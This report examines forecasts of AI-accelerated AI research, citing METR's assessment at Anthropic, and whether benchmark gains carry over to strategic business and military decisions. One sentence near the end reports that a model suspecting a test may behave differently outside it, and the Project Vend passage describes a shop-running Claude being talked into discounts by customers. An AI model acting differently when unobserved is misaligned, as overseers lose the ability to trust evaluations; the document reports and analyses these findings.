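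That is a good record for a detailed two-year scenario, but the percentage depends on which measures are included and how they are averaged. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the result from about 65% to 75%. The speedup of AI research, which drives the later events in the scenario, was far behind the other measures in August, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its starting value. The political predictions were also weaker. *AI 2027* predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

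### METR's visit to Anthropic

In November, a METR report changed the forecasts more than anything else had since the scenario appeared. A METR team had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

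Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a speedup from AI alone. The extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This takes more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI didn't increase. If researchers and computing power mattered equally, so that progress was proportional to the square root of each, researchers would need to be 1.7² = 2.9 times as productive to produce this speedup.

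Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The result also put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress on most of the other measures had been slower than in the scenario.

The authors then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

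| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |

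From this and other evidence, all the authors concluded that such a system will likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, then less than 14 months away. The straight-line method assumes AI won't speed up research any further, so a 2027 date doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop.

The full model's date is the hardest to defend. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure. Such runs were rare in August, and in them AI had usually reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. A model that gave an event less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure, and selecting its most extreme runs doesn't fix that. They looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved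 later.

### How much the METR estimate can support

METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3x and 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of it, the speedup from AI alone is between 1.24x and 2.6x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. At 1.4x, the speedup from AI alone would be about 1.3x. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so that result would have been close to what he expected.

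A sudden jump can also look like an acceleration. thezvi accepts that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The counterargument is that the newer, unreleased models continue the faster trend, and adding them raised an earlier estimate from 1.7x to 1.9x. Outsiders can't test this because it depends on Anthropic's own data.

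METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

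Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports caveats from METR beyond the redactions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Employees claimed to be 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit, and it has no confidence in that conclusion.

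Even with these caveats, there is a good case that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but the case for any particular date is much weaker. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that the date depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, whereas without compounding, a doubled pace only brings a year's worth of progress every six months. One year of noisy data can't show whether the acceleration is compounding.

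Even some who expect rapid progress think the group overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and complains that people who moved their forecasts so much had ignored months of similar statements from the companies. In August, Lifland gave a reason for caution. The group's first model had put a milestone similar to the Automated Coder in December 2028. He had chosen 2030 instead, to allow for errors he might not know about, and his date then looked better. In November he moved his forecast to 2027.

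### If nobody slows down

Since August the group has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before that, its members hadn't agreed whether to allow for government intervention, so their older dates aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones. The November forecast likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

People can easily omit that condition when they repeat the numbers. If the chance of a substantial slowdown is 30%, and a slowdown would rule out the final milestone before 2028, the 35–65% chance falls to 25–46%. A slowdown is plausible because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global one in September and, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The group itself wants a pause, which would prevent its forecast from being tested.

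### Strategy as an inference

Top-Expert-Dominating AI would by definition be able to set a company's direction or manage a crisis between states, but nothing in the forecast measures progress towards either. The inputs are software tasks, coding speed, revenue, benchmark scores and the pace of AI research, none of which involves an opponent who adapts.

Research taste comes closest to strategic judgment, because a researcher has to decide what to try before knowing what will work. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, tests part of research taste. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that the benchmark tested 20 models on eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments, a standard coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the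 best attempts of 24 specialists while using less than half the computing power on experiments.

By that measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited this result when he moved his forecast for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027. But the quality of the final results doubled only every 14.6 months. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) points out that the test leaves out the choice of problem, which is the most strategic decision a research director makes. The tasks also gave quick, checkable results.

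Automation figures also don't show whether AI can make strategic decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The 26% share could rise to 95% with people still deciding what the company should build. Halstead raises a related worry about the Automated Coder. If AI's reliability and judgment can't improve as fast as its technical skill, they could become the bottleneck, and the speedup would grow more slowly than the trend suggests.

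The group argues that AI able to do all AI research could cross this gap by finding out how to train models for everything else. That is plausible for any skill with plentiful feedback, and automated researchers might invent methods that need less of it. But more research doesn't make competitors react sooner or show the results of a five-year plan any earlier. An automated researcher could train a model on a million simulated market entries in a week, but it would still need some real ones to find out whether incumbents behave as they do in the simulation.

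## Do test results carry over to real strategic work?

The doubt about simulated market entries applies to every test of AI, since a score predicts success at work only if the test resembles the work in the ways that matter. Critics argue that real work is messier than tests, that strategy needs ideas that past data don't contain, that skill in one setting may not carry over to another, and that organisations may reserve decisions for people even when AI could make them. Trials with managers, shops and military planners provide some direct evidence.

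### Clean tests and messy work

METR rated its software tasks for messiness, using 16 features that make real work harder than a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, and progress on the messier tasks showed no sign of a plateau.

If messiness lowers performance without slowing its growth, it only delays the forecast capability. Suppose time horizons on messy work are a tenth as long. Making up the difference takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings, which is 14 months if horizons double every 131 days and 21 months if they double every 196 days. However, even METR's messier tasks were software tasks with set instructions and automatic scoring, which a firm doesn't have when it chooses a market.

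How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the work. METR also tested agents on tasks from its own software projects, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knew the code. An experienced executive is more like the maintainers because they already know the firm.

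### When people judge the whole result

Code can pass an automatic test and still be unusable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects, and automatic tests check whether an agent has solved each one. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

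The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, approval rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

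Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. Newer models' failures were less serious. Claude Opus 4 passed more of the automatic tests than its predecessor, but many of the additional passing changes were still poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality.

Approval rates also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had set a record at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim the models were incapable of producing acceptable work.

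The human changes in the study averaged about 17 lines of code, yet maintainers rejected almost a third of those that their own projects had accepted. Experts who judge a five-year plan will probably disagree even more, and no automatic test can catch the plans that don't work. A developer who trained a model on such judgments would be using a very noisy signal.

### Other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to tasks beyond METR's own. Its preliminary comparison found roughly similar horizons for software, science questions, mathematics contests and video understanding, but a horizon about 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen.

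However, a large gap can close quickly. On OSWorld, the benchmark behind the low figure for computer use, the best score nearly tripled in about a year. This supports the view that AI improves in most areas that developers can measure and train for. None of the domains required choosing a direction for an organisation, so the comparison can't show how far behind AI is in strategic work, or whether it is improving there at the same rate.

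### Whether past data can supply a new theory

Some strategy researchers think the gap is one of kind, and that more progress of the same sort won't close it. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue as follows:

1. A language model learns from associations in existing text, so it favours claims that the text often repeats.
2. A new strategy starts from a belief that the existing evidence doesn't support, which they call a data-belief asymmetry.
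3. A person who holds such a belief can use a theory of cause and effect to work out which experiments would produce the missing evidence.
4. A system that keeps its beliefs in proportion to its data has no reason to try those experiments.

They imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when Galileo was defending the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Most texts would have put the Earth at the centre, so the model would have called Galileo deluded. It would have been more likely to accept the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a famous astronomer whose writings on the subject were popular.

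Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. His data seemed sound, but the weight of birds doesn't set the limit for machines. Felin and Holweg argue that he could not have known which facts mattered without a theory of flight. Similarly, a firm that plans to sell directly to customers might study every failed attempt to enter a market and miss that all the entrants had sold through shops.

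The example also weakens Felin and Holweg's argument, because LeConte and the other eminent scientists who agreed with him were human too. People have held many beliefs that contradicted the evidence, and most were wrong. A willingness to ignore the data is valuable only when something else distinguishes the correct beliefs from the incorrect ones. For Felin and Holweg, that is the experiment that eventually follows.

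Felin and several critics continued the argument in a debate published in March 2026 by Csaszar and colleagues. Csaszar replied that people also learn only from past experience, and that a machine needn't think like a person to get good results, just as an aeroplane needn't flap its wings to fly. An AI system could generate huge numbers of possible strategies, have several agents criticise them and test the remaining ones in simulations.

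Karim Lakhani, who runs experiments on AI in companies, objected that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. He pointed out that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. He also argued that AI should be compared with real experts, not with a perfect reasoner. In one study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed 49% of cavities and had a false-positive rate of 31%.

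Felin answered with research on investors. Venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools got better at picking companies that resembled past successes, but became less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, enormous successes. A firm that relies on rankings like those in the Kickstarter tournament faces the same danger. But the investors' tools were mostly statistical models fitted to past deals, and a language model that can reason about a company's plan might make different mistakes.

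He also pointed to language models that researchers in Zurich trained only on texts from before set cutoff dates, the earliest of which is 1913. These are close to the imagined model of 1633, and in his view they summarise the dominant beliefs of their time without predicting what came next. If their name, Ranke-4B, refers to four billion parameters, they are tiny by current standards. A fairer test would train a much larger model on texts from before 1900, ask it which experiments on flight were worth doing, and compare its answers with the experiments that worked.

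AI has solved important open problems in mathematics since Felin and Holweg wrote in 2024 that a language model cannot solve new problems or generate new knowledge, so the broadest version of the argument is wrong. Past data are also enough for some strategic judgments. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues describe a study in which machine learning models trained on past acquisitions predicted the stock market's reaction to new ones better than human decision makers did.

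In a narrower version of the argument that still holds, the obstacle is a shortage of feedback, which human strategists face too. A mathematician or a program can check a proof soon after a model writes it, but the only conclusive test of a new business theory is to try it, which costs money and may take years. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who took part in the debate, notes that training a model for a particular kind of judgment depends on having good answers to learn from, and that nobody knows what those would look like for major innovative decisions. She also cites several studies that found language models' ideas less novel than people's.

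### Skills that stayed within one game

AI systems have beaten strong players at strategy games for a decade, and each new game lacked a simplification that critics had pointed to in the previous one.

| System | Game | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Far too many positions to search | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Hidden information, moves in real time | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |
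| Cicero (2022) | Diplomacy | Negotiation and alliances among seven players | Top 10% of those who played more than one game |

Google DeepMind built the first two systems and Meta built Cicero. None of the three could do anything outside its own game, and AlphaStar even needed a separately trained agent for each of the three factions in StarCraft. A leading Go program had become superhuman against the kinds of opponent it met in training, but in 2023 an amateur beat it in 14 of 15 games with an encircling tactic that most human players would have noticed.

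Csaszar draws a more hopeful lesson from these games. Chess and Go programs combine a fairly rough evaluation of each position with a search through enormous numbers of moves, so a program that evaluates business strategies imperfectly might also succeed if it could compare millions of them. But a Go program can compute exactly what position each move produces, and a firm can't simulate its market that way.

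Unlike a game program, a general language model can solve planning puzzles, forecast elections and run a simulated company without being retrained for each task. This breadth weakens the comparison with AlphaGo, but it doesn't guarantee that skill carries over evenly between tasks. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues describe a set of business simulations by Allen and McDonald in which language models improved impressively overall, but the newest ones had become worse at managing uncertainty, a decline that an average score would have hidden.

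Analogies are a more direct test of transfer, because strategists often use them to apply experience from one setting to another. Apple, for example, had done well by designing its own phone chips and concluded that the same approach would improve its laptops. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues report on an experiment by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that compared people with eight language models at matching past cases to business problems. The models rarely missed a valid analogy, whereas people often did. But the models also often proposed analogies that sounded coherent and didn't fit, a mistake people seldom made.

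A false analogy can lead a firm to spend millions on a strategy that worked elsewhere for reasons that don't apply to the firm, while missing a good analogy only means losing an opportunity. The result therefore suggests having a model propose comparisons and a person reject most of them, at least until models become more selective.

### What AI can do and what it may decide

Even an excellent AI strategist would change little if nobody let it make decisions. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factory owners little gain when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after the owners had redesigned their buildings and working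 practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, with people staying in control and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already spreading much faster than this. A doctor or lawyer can start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer to rebuild anything. The group also expects AI to speed up AI research, which would leave organisations less time to adjust.

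The two sides are partly describing different things. Asking a chatbot for advice requires no one's permission, but letting it commit a company's money does. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues capture the difference with four levels of delegation:

| Role given to AI | What the AI does | How people stay responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Gathers and summarises information | They make every decision |
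| Associate | Proposes options within a frame that people set | They choose among the options |
| Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions, such as prices, within limits | They audit it and set rules for when it must consult them |
| Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments, such as acquisitions | They must first settle its authority and who is liable |

The first role is already common. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues expect further delegation to depend on whether an organisation can score the AI's decisions credibly and often, limit or reverse its mistakes, set goals that don't encourage it to game the measure, and hold someone accountable.

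Daily price changes at an online shop meet most of these conditions. Sales figures arrive within hours, a price floor limits losses, and a manager can undo a bad change the next morning. Entering a rival's market meets almost none of them, because the results are slow, the costs can't be recovered and the goal is vague.

These conditions explain why adoption can be slow in one field and fast in another. Once a trusted measure showed that trading algorithms did better than people, competition quickly led firms to hand trading decisions to machines. People can therefore delegate decisions to AI before it reasons about causes as a strategist does. They may do so first where results are easiest to measure, even if a person's reasoning there would be shallow.

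Adoption is also a poor guide to ability. A board might refuse to delegate to a system that would do better than its executives, or hand over decisions to one that only writes convincing reports. An executive who keeps formal authority but approves every AI recommendation has in practice delegated the decision. The sociologist James Evans, another participant in the debate, reports experiments in which people who received a single credible recommendation from an AI tended to accept it without much thought. They felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. They judged better when they watched AI systems with opposing views argue.

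### Managers who used AI

Experiments with managers test whether AI improves decisions that people still make. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis and colleagues (2026) asked 348 people to evaluate two startups and predict which would be more successful. Some had help from a language model and others didn't, and some in each group worked under time pressure.

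People with a language model considered more kinds of factors but went into less detail on each. Their foresight didn't change significantly. They also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their analysis.

The experiment can't rule out a useful improvement. If each person made one choice that was either right or wrong, and half used AI, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 10 percentage points. If AI had raised accuracy from 55% to 62%, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

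Even so, the result contrasts with the Kickstarter tournament, where Csaszar and colleagues found that several models on their own predicted better than managers. The models and tasks differed, but part of the explanation may be that a good forecast helps only people who know when to trust it. Someone who reads a long, fluent analysis still has to judge which of its points matter, which is the skill the exercise was testing.

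Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested whether a specially designed system does better than a general chatbot. They recruited 976 managers online, taught them all the same method for developing a theory of how a decision creates value, and gave them a strategic problem about an acquisition. Each manager worked alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a system whose AI assistants guide the user through the method. The experiment used a simplified version of Aristotle with three assistants instead of the full ten.

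Both tools made managers more confident and more optimistic about their theories. GPT-4o also modestly improved quality, as rated by experts. Aristotle didn't raise average quality, but it helped experienced managers without making them overconfident. Highly educated participants, such as those with PhDs, became more confident without producing better work.

The differences between groups of managers are less certain than the overall averages, because researchers who compare enough groups will find some differences by chance. Experts also rated the theories without seeing how the decisions turned out. If a polished explanation impresses experts as much as it reassures managers, part of the improvement in quality could simply reflect better writing.

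Lakhani cites an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20% worse on tasks outside them. In another, at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it on product innovation tasks. The harm in the first experiment matters as much as the benefit because the consultants weren't told which kind of task they faced. Both experiments used real employees, but the researchers set the tasks.

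The BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy's research arm, makes a similar criticism of business experiments in general. All the studies it knew of took place in artificial conditions, whereas executives face changing problems that nobody has defined for them, often with inaccurate data.

Benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to usefulness, as software development shows. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed down open-source developers working on their own projects, when leading models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems unaided. That finding is now old, and the current effect is harder to measure. METR reports that many developers run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much work a person gets done. The same problem would arise in measuring how much AI helps a manager who consults it on every decision.

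### Real shops and military exercises

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people restocked the shelves. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the trial, reports that the model made a string of bad decisions and lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts.

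Later that year, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools and stricter procedures and mostly made a profit, although customers could still manipulate them. Anthropic changed the models and the procedures together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models' own business ability. Most company simulations can't reveal this weakness to manipulation because their customers follow a formula. The shop's customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed finding arguments that worked on the models.

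Running an office shop is closer to the unit manager's role than to the chief executive's. The owner had already chosen the type of business and its location, the losses were small, and sales showed within days whether a price was too high.

In a 2025 US Air Force experiment on planning under time pressure, AI tools proposed courses of action within about ten seconds, while human teams took minutes and produced fewer options. A senior officer said that not all of the AI's options were viable. The speed helps less if an experienced officer must check every option for flaws, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. The experiment also dealt with tactical rather than strategic decisions, and the commander's goal was already clear.

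A model that suspects a test may also behave differently outside it, as Chupilkin's experiment suggested.

A company with many branches could run a better trial of strategic decisions. It could randomly assign regions to AI or managers, have each choose half of the new locations, and compare profits after three years. This would involve real customers and competitors, and enough decisions to separate judgment from luck. But the company would have replaced the tested model several times before the results arrived.
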